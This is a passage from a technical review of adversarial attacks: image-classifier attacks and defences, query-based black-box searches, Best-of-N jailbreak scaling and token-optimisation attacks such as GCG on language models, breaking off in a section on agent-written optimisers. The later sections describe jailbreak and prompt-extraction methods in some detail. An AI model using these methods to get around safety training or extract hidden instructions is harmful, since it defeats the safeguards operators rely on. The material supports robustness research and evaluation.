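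The hardest of these facts to prove is that the gradient stays nearly constant, which depends on the size of the image. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of several terms, one of which is the largest entry in the gradients of the network's layers. In a larger image the gradient is spread over more entries, so this term shrinks towards zero while the others stay bounded. More input dimensions therefore make the search easier and also bring the adversarial example relatively closer.

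### What the theorems leave out

The theorem of Daniely and Mehalel applies to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function. The last condition excludes ReLU, though they conjecture that the result holds there too. Some limit on depth is probably necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth of a random ReLU network grows as a large enough power of d, its output is essentially constant, so it has no adversarial examples.

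The constants are also far too loose for images of ordinary size. With three convolutional layers, the values of a and C in the proof allow a step of length 147,000 or more, while a photograph with 150,528 values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The theorem describes what happens as images grow without limit. It is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't predict how much an attacker has to change a real photograph.

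Random weights are the most important restriction, because nobody deploys an untrained network. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled each image vector to a length of 28, and gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units of most of them.

Some theory also covers trained networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data that lie on a flat, low-dimensional surface in the input space. Training never adjusts the parts of the weights that point off this surface, so they keep their random starting values and the network stays sensitive in those directions. Engineers could reduce this sensitivity by giving the starting weights a variance of 1/d² instead of the usual 1/d. An attacker who moves off the surface then needs a change about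 as large as the input itself. Penalising large weights during training also helps, because it gradually shrinks the parts that the data leave untouched. At least in this simple setting, adversarial examples are easy to find because of how engineers normally initialise networks.

### Masked gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist within the limit. Researchers call this gradient masking if it happens because the gradient is zero, wrong or too noisy to follow.

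*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies networks that read marks on ballots. The trained networks often put all their confidence in one of two answers, which made the gradient of the loss so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounded it to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays where it started and the network appears to withstand it. Switching to a loss that compares the network's raw scores fixed this, because those scores still have a usable slope when the probabilities derived from them have reached 0 and 1.

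The same fault had misled researchers in 2016, when a defence called defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence had made the network's raw scores so large that the gradient of the usual loss vanished. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the raw scores instead and succeeded every time.

Many other defences failed in similar ways. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Some defences added random noise to the input, which an attacker can average over. Others inserted a processing step with no useful gradient, which an attacker can replace with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. By 2020, researchers knew to test a proposed defence with adaptive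 attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 recent defences they examined, most of which had been tested this way. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, attributes some of the slow progress on small perturbations to weak evaluations.

Researchers can spot masking without designing a new attack. One check is to raise the perturbation limit. This can only add solutions, so an attack that succeeds less often at a higher limit must be missing some. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports this pattern for one of its networks. Another check is to compare PGD with an attack that uses only the network's outputs. The second attack has less information and should do worse, so if it does better, the gradient is misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran this comparison on a range of classifiers, using an attack that estimates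 the slope from a few dozen trial inputs. PGD was the stronger attack on all but one type of model, which turned out to have masked gradients.

A gradient attack can fail even when the gradient is useful. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, and traces their failures to the rule for accepting a step. PGD takes every step, including those that make the attack worse. A random search called Sparse-RS keeps only the changes that help, which protects it from masked gradients. But it picks pixels at random, and with 50 pixels to change in an ImageNet picture, it did worse than a gradient attack on three of five networks.

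### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers would not have to tune their own attacks, and could not be misled by tuning them badly. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, it combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the standard loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss based on differences between raw scores;
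- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the answer changes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and changes random square patches of the image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The different losses guard against vanishing gradients, and Square Attack guards against gradients that are useless for any other reason. When Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published defences, it lowered the robust accuracy of nearly all of them. (Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.)

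Some researchers also combine attacks they choose themselves. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports an ensemble accuracy, which is the share of images the network classifies correctly both without an attack and under each of four attacks: FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, and Carlini-Wagner. Different attacks can succeed on different images, so this figure can be lower than the accuracy under any one of the four. The paper also gives results under AutoAttack.

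People can design defences that happen to defeat a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks networks by AutoAttack but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and it restricts which kinds of defence may enter. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is only an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it, and establishing a lower bound requires a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verification program proves that the network is robust everywhere within the limit. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks in that paper have only seven layers, and such proofs become much harder for larger networks.

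### Adversarial training

Masking leaves the adversarial examples in place and makes them harder to reach. Adversarial training tries to remove them, by choosing parameters θ that minimise the worst loss within the limit:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, each round of adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those examples. The algorithm in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) works this way.

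The success of adversarial training depends on the attack used. Bubeck and colleagues recount that Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to resist one-step attacks, but Madry and colleagues later showed that multi-step attacks still fooled them. Training against multi-step attacks gave better robustness and became the standard method. It takes a lot of compute because every training step includes a whole search for adversarial examples.

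Researchers still try to train networks against one-step attacks, and sometimes the network learns to defeat those attacks without becoming robust. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one such fast method collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the PGD variants had missed, which suggests that the safeguard had not simply masked the gradient.

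When a search fails on an adversarially trained network, it is often because there is no adversarial example within the limit. The results in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collected the scores of all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, are consistent with this. The best CIFAR-10 network classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255, so the attack succeeded on only about one in five of the images the network had classified correctly. For ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the best robust accuracy was 62.12%. Typical networks were less robust than these, and the 98 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 averaged 53.4%. The newest of those 98 dated from 2024, so the record had stood for some time.

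Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 networks were an average of 7.6 points less accurate than normally trained networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best normally trained network of any design.

More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of training data. They trained a network that reached 74% on CIFAR-10, but in their curves robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. In a small test, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled this network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the attacks had changed the images so much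 that they no longer matched their labels. So a limit of 8/255 is slightly too large for images this small, and a few of the remaining "adversarial examples" are not mistakes by the network.

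## Searching with queries alone, and how success grows with attempts

Projected gradient descent needs the slope of the loss for every input number. A white-box attacker gets all the slopes from one backward pass through the network, which takes little longer than an ordinary run. A black-box attacker has to measure them from outside. If the network returns scores, the direct method is to raise one input number by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the losses:

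slope for number i ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a change of 1 in number i and 0 in all the others. This takes 2d queries for the whole gradient. Comparing each raised value with the unchanged input brings the total down to d + 1, so every step still costs about d queries.

*ZOO* (2017), which introduced an early attack of this kind, reports that estimating one gradient for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input numbers, takes 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds each. For ordinary ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the three gradient steps that Doldo and colleagues typically needed would take about 900,000 queries. The *ZOO* attack avoids computing full gradients by estimating the slopes for a few input numbers at a time and adjusting those numbers before moving on to others. It gives priority to the pixels that matter most.

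### Random directions and slack

An attacker can also nudge all the input numbers at once in a random direction u. The change in the loss, divided by the size of the nudge μ, is the slope along u. Multiplying that slope by u gives a vector that points along the gradient on average. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) writes the resulting step, with n random directions, as

x_new = x − λ · average over i of { [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)] / μ } · uᵢ,

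where f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower and λ is the step size. Each step now takes n + 1 queries, and the attacker chooses n.

Estimating the gradient from a few random directions is less accurate. In d dimensions, n random directions capture only about √(n/d) of the gradient's length, which is 2.6% for 100 directions and a photograph of 150,528 numbers. An attacker who needs the shortest possible change therefore still has to make on the order of d queries.

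The perturbation limit is usually larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so most attackers don't need the exact gradient. If the limit is k times that distance and the network is nearly linear, they only need a direction whose cosine similarity with the gradient is at least 1/k, and finding one takes about d/k² queries. With k = 10, the photograph needs about 1,500 queries instead of 150,000, so k can affect the number of queries more than the number of pixels does.

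*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding for L∞ attacks. Getting the sign right for the largest 20–30% of the gradient's entries was enough to fool networks on more than 70% of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Square Attack

Attackers save far more queries by choosing directions to which image networks are especially sensitive. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this most clearly. Its method, one of the four in AutoAttack, needs only the network's scores. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by the maximum allowed amount. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets each colour inside it to the upper or lower limit, and runs the network. It keeps the change only if the correct label's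 lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks. The squares start at 5% of the image and get smaller on a fixed schedule.

Squares work well because most image networks begin with filters that each process a small patch, such as 3 by 3 pixels. A change has its largest effect on a filter when it covers the whole patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the largest number of whole patches. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 patches of 3 by 3 pixels, a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, and 36 scattered pixels may contain none.

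They tested each component on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an ordinary ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of 0.05. That is about 13 brightness steps out of 255, or about three times the 4/255 limit used in several experiments above. Every version in the table started from stripes and fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly.

| Pixels changed together | Direction of change | Average queries | Median queries |
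|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Separate for each pixel | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | Same within each colour | 339 | 53 |
| A square | Separate for each pixel | 153 | 15 |
| A square | Same within each colour | 73 | 11 |

The photograph has 150,528 numbers in every row, but the average number of queries falls by a factor of more than five. Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients, needed 727 queries on average and failed on 1.4% of images. On another network, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network at least half the time. Square Attack's advantage was smaller under an L2 limit, where it averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50 and Bandits averaged 939.

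When gradients are masked, Square Attack can do better than an attack with full access to the network. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested L2 changes of up to 2.5 on an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained for L∞ robustness. The network still classified 36.0% of images correctly under projected gradient descent with 100 random restarts, but only 2.4% under one run of Square Attack.

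### When the network returns only a label

Some services return only a label, without scores. A small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from it at most points. At the decision boundary, however, whether the label changes depends on the direction of the change to the input.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built a search around this fact. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as the original photograph mixed with heavy noise, and repeats three steps:

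1. Search along the line back to the original for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the stretch of line in which that point can lie.
2. From just beside the boundary, try B random nudges. Count a nudge as +1 if the network is wrong afterwards and −1 if it is right, and compute the average of (±1)·u. This average points approximately along the gradient, into the region where the network is wrong.
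3. Move in that direction, then return to the first step. The new boundary point is normally closer to the original.

The line search has to end very close to the boundary, because in high dimensions almost every random nudge runs nearly parallel to it. From a point slightly too far away, nearly all the nudges give the same answer. Getting close enough takes few queries, since the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the dimension d. Most of the queries go into the second step, which starts with 100 nudges and uses more in later rounds.

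On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack by Chen and colleagues reached a median L2 distance from the original image of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. An older method that takes a random walk along the decision boundary was still at 31.95 after 5,000. Chen and colleagues report that their attack matched the distances of white-box attacks after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The comparison favors their attack, because it could produce any wrong label while the white-box attacks had to produce a particular one. When their attack also had to produce a particular label, its median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95.

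Later methods needed fewer queries because they searched fewer dimensions or started with better guesses. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes versions of HopSkipJump that search only low-frequency patterns, and others that use gradients from a substitute network the attacker owns.

The attack by Liu and colleagues uses no substitute model. It chooses its first pattern without queries, using the frequencies in which the photograph varies most, which are usually the ones networks are most sensitive to. The pattern contains runs of neighbouring pixels that all change in the same direction, and the attack then flips whole runs instead of single pixels. This reduces the search from about 150,000 numbers to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs.

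This attack used only the model's labels and the same limit of 0.05 as the Square Attack tests. It fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 66% of images within 100 queries and on all of them within 3,000, with a median of 39 queries and an average of 180. On four commercial image-labelling services, it succeeded on between 75% and 100% of images, averaging about 20 queries.

Liu and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images with 5,000 queries. This seems inconsistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found a median L∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, well inside the limit. Liu and colleagues may have used the L2 version of HopSkipJump. ADBA, a recent attack that also searches over patterns of signs, is a fairer comparison. It succeeded on 99% of images within 3,000 queries, with a median of 100 queries.

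Adversarial training still makes a large difference. With 1,000 queries, the new attack fooled robust networks on about half of ImageNet images and just over a fifth of CIFAR-10 images, even though CIFAR-10 images have about a fiftieth as many pixel values.

### How few queries could be enough?

When an attack succeeds with a certain number of queries, that number is clearly enough, but a better attack might need fewer. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) look for the minimum number of queries that any attack would need.

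The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training examples. The classifier assigns one of two labels to each input, and a query reveals only that label. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that changes each possible input by at most ε in L2 norm. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier could cause. The query complexity is the smallest q that allows success for 99% of training sets.

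The general lower bound comes from counting. Each answer is one of two labels, so q answers can form at most 2^q patterns, and the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then 2^q rules work against at most 2^q · s of them, and success for 99% requires

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s).

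If no single rule works on more than one in a million classifiers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. A classifier is therefore hard to attack when it has what Głuch and Urbanke call high entropy, meaning that its errors could have fallen in many different places.

The bound applies to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In the test case, the two classes are parallel line segments, and the boundary between them wiggles according to where the training examples happened to fall. Knowing one stretch of the boundary is little help in predicting the next. The number of queries an attacker needs to reach a large enough share of the white-box success grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary were a straight line, two short searches would locate it, however many examples the classifier had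 learned from. Inputs have two dimensions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the learning method.

Another case uses the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues and their network that squares its hidden values. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid. About d² numbers fully describe it, so Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attack with about d² queries exists. They prove a lower bound on queries proportional to d, but only for a simplified version in which all the errors lie in one cap of the sphere. The claim that the real network is at least as hard to attack is a conjecture.

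They also show that, for some learning algorithms, higher accuracy forces the attacker to ask more. The condition is that no point near the data is much more likely than average to be misclassified when the training set is random. If the classifier's error rate is δ, a white-box attacker could raise it to η, and C measures how uneven the errors are, then

q ≥ log₂(η / 3Cδ).

This guarantees only 64 queries even when errors are uniform (C = 1), the error rate is 10^−20 and a white-box attacker can reach 50%.

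These minimums are not comparable with the 39 or 73 queries of the image attacks, which use that many for each image. This attacker makes all the queries in advance and then has to handle every input without making more. The counting argument also assumes one bit per answer, so it does not cover services that return detailed scores. It further assumes that the training data is secret. If the attacker had the training set and the algorithm involved no randomness, they could rebuild the classifier without any queries.

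Głuch and Urbanke do not prove any results about ordinary deep networks. They suspect that query complexity is closely connected to how many ways a classifier can vary, but show that the VC dimension, a standard measure of this, does not capture the connection. They leave open how query complexity depends on the number of parameters, and whether a general defence could force an attacker to make exponentially many queries.

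### Trying again at random

The image attacks use each answer to decide what to try next. A much simpler search chooses each attempt without using earlier answers and continues until one works. Attackers use it on language models to get a jailbreak, which is a response to a request that the model's training should have made it refuse. They vary the prompt at random, and because the model usually chooses its words partly at random too, even repeating the same prompt can produce a different response. Researchers call this method Best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts.

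Suppose first that every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. All N attempts then fail with probability

(1 − p)^N.

This falls exponentially. With p = 0.1, the chance of failure after 100 attempts is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003.

Real prompts differ, however. A model may answer one harmful request on every fifth attempt and another on every ten-thousandth. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), so Beta(1, 9) has the same mean as before, 0.1. Its density at a success chance p is 9(1 − p)^8, which is highest for the most resistant prompts. The average chance of failure is

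∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N · 9(1 − p)^8 dp = 9 / (9 + N).

After 100 attempts this is 9/109, or about 8%, which is some 3,000 times the figure for a fixed p.

| Attempts | Failure if every prompt has p = 0.1 | Failure if p follows Beta(1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | about 10^−46 | 0.9% |

Attacks on the easy prompts tend to succeed early, so the prompts that remain are mostly hard ones. After 100 failures, a prompt whose p was drawn from Beta(1, 9) has an expected success chance of only 1 in 110 on the next attempt, whereas with p fixed at 0.1 the chance would still be 1 in 10. The earlier rule that a search takes 1/p tries on average also fails when p varies between prompts. With p fixed at 0.1, the average is 10 tries. Under Beta(1, 9), half the prompts take nine tries or fewer, but the average is infinite because a few take so long.

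For any α and β, Feng and colleagues derive

failure after N attempts = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^−α,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation is for large N. The exponent α depends on how many prompts have a success chance close to zero. By the time an attacker has made N attempts, most of the prompts still standing have a chance of roughly 1/N or less, and the share of such prompts shrinks as N^−α. For the attacks that Feng and colleagues studied, α was often below 1. With α = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

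The success rate on one attempt is therefore a poor guide to the rate on many. Of two attacks on the model GPT-4.1-mini, the one that was worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues get better predictions by estimating α from the first n attempts and extending the curve:

failure at N ≈ failure at n · (n/N)^α.

Using 100 attempts per prompt, this method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

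### A dispute about the shape of the curve

The power law entered this field as an observation. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, plotted attack success rate (ASR) against the number of attempts for a range of models and found that the formula

−log(ASR) = a·N^−b

fitted well. When the success rate is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is the same power law that the Beta distribution produces, with b in the place of α. Hughes and colleagues used it to forecast results from a tenth of the attempts. They also noticed that for some models, including GPT-4o, the curve seemed to bend downwards, so that failure was falling faster than a power law allows.

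According to Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Halder and colleagues later reported that improvement follows a power law at first and becomes exponential at large N. If that holds for language models in general, persistent attackers would succeed much sooner than the power law predicts.

Biroli's own paper, from September 2026, disputes both descriptions. It borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. Here a safe response is the trap, and an attempt succeeds with probability

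p = exp(−A − H/T).

The barrier A is fixed for each prompt, the barrier H changes at random with each variation of the prompt, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Five numbers describe a language model: the average and spread of A across prompts, the average and spread of prompts' susceptibility to variation, and the correlation between A and susceptibility.

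In this trap model, the combined barrier roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. The chance of success is therefore approximately log-normal, with fewer values very close to zero than any Beta distribution has. As a result, the chance that all N attempts fail never becomes a power law in N. Its exponent, the slope on a log-log plot, keeps rising roughly in proportion to log N.

Biroli tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful prompts. A separate run on two of the models made 10,000 attempts per prompt. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to more than 2 by N = 100 to 1,000 and did not level off.

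A rising exponent alone does not rule out the Beta distribution. Under Beta(1, 9), the exponent after N attempts is N/(9 + N), which rises from 0.1 at the first attempt to 0.9 at the hundredth before levelling off at 1. Extrapolation is a better test, and it shows that the trap model describes these data somewhat better than the Beta distribution does. When Biroli fitted each formula to the first 100 attempts and predicted failure rates up to 10,000 attempts, the trap model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta distribution by 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. A simple power law did even worse in some tests, with errors of up to a factor of 20.

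Biroli attributes the exponential end of the curve to the size of the test set. The average failure rate over P prompts is a sum of P exponentials, one for each prompt. Once N is large enough, only the hardest prompt still contributes, and the total becomes

(1 − p_min)^N / P,

where p_min is that prompt's success chance. This must happen with any finite set in which every prompt can eventually succeed. In a set of 400 prompts drawn from Beta(1, 9), the hardest would typically have a chance of about 1 in 3,600, so the power law would give way to an exponential after a few thousand attempts. With more prompts, the change would come later. Biroli found the same pattern by taking random subsets of the 400 prompts: the larger the subset, the later the curve turned exponential. This is strong evidence for these data, though it does not prove that the exponential regime in Halder and colleagues'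 data has the same cause.

The experiments are also limited by their models, which are small by current standards, and by their method of varying the prompts, which in most runs requires white-box access. However, a smaller test with a black-box method gave similar results.

Deciding what counts as a success is a more serious problem. Biroli used an automated judge that marked 4.4% of one set of responses as unsafe, while a stricter judge marked 0.3% of the same responses. When people checked a sample of the responses marked unsafe, they agreed with only 14% of the first judge's labels and 79% of the second's. The trap model still predicted best with the stricter labels, but the numbers that describe each language model changed.

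Repetition magnifies such errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as jailbreaks, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success, even if the language model never says anything harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeatedly sending unchanged requests appeared to succeed for every request when the test only checked for refusal phrases. A stricter judge put the success rate at 50%, and an informal check by hand put it at 42%.

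## Searching over text, where candidates are discrete

An attacker can break a language model's training through random variation, without knowing the model's parameters. An attacker with white-box access can also compute gradients, which make adversarial images easy to find. Gradients help less with text because they describe the effect of small changes, which text doesn't allow.

### Between the tokens

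A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of between 2,000 and 4,000 numbers in many small current models. Everything after this step is continuous, so an attacker can compute the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the embedding. But text can only produce the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary, which are perhaps 128,000 isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A small step along the gradient leads to a point that matches no token, and the jump to a real token is often too long for the gradient to predict its effect on the loss.

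An invented example with two numbers per embedding shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the current token sits at (0, 0) and that changing its embedding to (a, b) gives

loss = 10(a − 1)² + 0.1b².

At the current token the loss is 10, with a slope of −20 along a and 0 along b. The lowest loss is at (1, 0), where there is no token. The vocabulary offers three replacements:

| Token | Embedding | Loss predicted from the slope | Distance from the lowest point | Actual loss |
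|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.5, 0) | −20 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Q | (1, 3) | −10 | 3 | 0.9 |
| R | (3, 0) | −50 | 2 | 40 |

The slope ranks the three tokens in exactly the wrong order. Going to the lowest point and rounding to the nearest token doesn't work either. This gives P, but Q has a lower loss despite being six times as far from the lowest point, because the loss barely changes along b. The only sure way to find the best token is to try all three.

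### Forcing a chosen output

In the standard version of the problem, the attacker chooses L input tokens x so that the model outputs a particular sequence of T tokens, t₁ to t_T. The token-forcing loss measures how far the model is from doing so:

loss(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to T.

Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next target token, given the input and the preceding target tokens. The sum is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole target, so it is zero when the model is certain to produce the target. Papers often report the average per token instead. An average of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 50% for each target token. Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the average would be ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 if the model gave equal probability to every token.

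The attacker can compute the loss in one run of the model by supplying the target along with the input and reading off all T predictions at once. This is called teacher forcing, and it can make a search look more successful than it is, because in real use the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) describes optimised inputs on which Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of the target tokens correctly under teacher forcing, but only 0.4% when it generated the text itself. Nearly all the errors under teacher forcing were in the first two tokens, and during generation everything after them went wrong.

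### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the usual starting point for these searches. Zou and colleagues published it in 2023 as a way to find jailbreaks, but it works with any loss that has a gradient. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), for example, uses it to look for the responses that get the highest and lowest scores from a reward model, a network that rates answers.

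Suppose that the target is "seven green umbrellas" and that the input starts as 20 exclamation marks. GCG then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, this is possible because one can write a token as a list of zeros with a single 1. Looking up its embedding is then a matrix multiplication, which has a gradient.
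2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would lower the loss, and make a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position. The default length is 256.
3. Create a batch of candidates. For each one, pick a random position in the current input and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

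With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an input of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single swaps. One gradient ranks them all, for about the cost of three ordinary runs. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, use 128 candidates per step and 500 steps, which are fairly typical settings. At each step GCG tests only one in 5,000 of the possible swaps, and in the whole search it tests 64,000 inputs out of

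32,000^20 ≈ 10^90.

The last step protects the search from bad predictions like those in the table, so the gradient only has to put some good tokens on the shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the gradient with an estimate from the model's hidden activations. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, since the search still uses the actual loss to choose which swap to keep.

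GCG can get stuck when no single token swap helps, even if changing two tokens together would. It also keeps only the best candidate at each step, though one of the others might have led to a better result. Xiao and colleagues split 500 steps into ten searches of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for another 50 steps each. This generally worked better than a single 500-step search for GCG and two methods derived from it. Part of the gain came from a better rule for choosing which searches to continue.

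Restricting the vocabulary shrinks the search space but has mixed effects on success. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) tried to make a Llama-2 model repeat its hidden instructions. Two inputs built from a set of 25,420 ordinary tokens succeeded 69% and 73% of the time, while one built from a set of 1,582 tokens without letters succeeded 80% of the time. On a task that required a specific false promise from a customer-service chatbot, the set without letters succeeded 10% of the time, whereas most inputs from the larger set worked every time. The search also did poorly with very small sets, such as 64 invisible characters. What the tokens can express seems to matter more than how many there are, at least until very few remain.

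### Blending tokens, or ignoring the gradient

Continuous relaxation is an alternative to swapping tokens one at a time. Each position holds a weighted blend of many tokens' embeddings, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. The result has to be real text, so the method must eventually convert each blend to a single token. PEZ and GBDA are early methods of this kind. A later one, ADC, reduces the number of tokens in each blend as the model gets more of the target right, so the final conversion changes little.

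Other methods make random changes instead of using gradients, and keep the changes that lower the loss, much as Square Attack does with images.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, gave 14 optimisers the same amount of computation on four open models and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. HotFlip, a gradient-based method from 2018 and an ancestor of GCG, came last, and PEZ and GBDA were near the bottom. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. PAL, which is GCG with small changes to how it samples candidates, had the best average rank, at about 3.

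RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, ranked about 5. That is statistically indistinguishable from GCG, so much of GCG's success must come from testing many candidates and keeping the best. But the gradient still helps. PAL, which differs from RAL only in using the gradient, ranked two places better, and a gap of 1.48 is enough for statistical significance.

A different comparison makes gradient-free search look much worse and some relaxations look better. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 published methods on targets made of random tokens. The table gives the average loss per target token for some of them.

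| Method | Approach | Loss on Llama-2-7B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps chosen with the gradient | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| PGD, adapted to text | Continuous relaxation | 3.54 | 4.44 |
| ADC | Continuous relaxation | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | Continuous relaxation | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Continuous relaxation | 10.86 | 11.21 |
| LLS | No gradient | 8.66 | 10.51 |
| PRS | No gradient | 9.82 | 12.33 |

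PGD and ADC did about as well as GCG on average, so blending tokens can work. The gradient-free methods barely got the loss below 10.4, which is what a Llama-2 model would score if it gave every token the same probability. The difference from Ben-Tov and Sharif's results may arise because RAL was not tested here, but the choice of target may also explain it. Ben-Tov and Sharif used ordinary sentences, which may already be fairly probable under the model, so a random swap has a reasonable chance of helping. A sequence of random tokens starts out extremely improbable, so the search probably needs more guidance.

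### Optimisers written by AI agents

In work published in March 2026, Panfilov and colleagues gave AI agents the code and results of the 33 published methods in the comparison and told the agents to write a better one.

Each target was 10 random tokens, and the optimiser could choose 15 input tokens. Random targets are useful because the optimiser can't rely on the meaning of the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^77 possible inputs. Each search had a budget of 10^17 arithmetic operations, enough for fewer than 300,000 runs of a model with 7 billion parameters.

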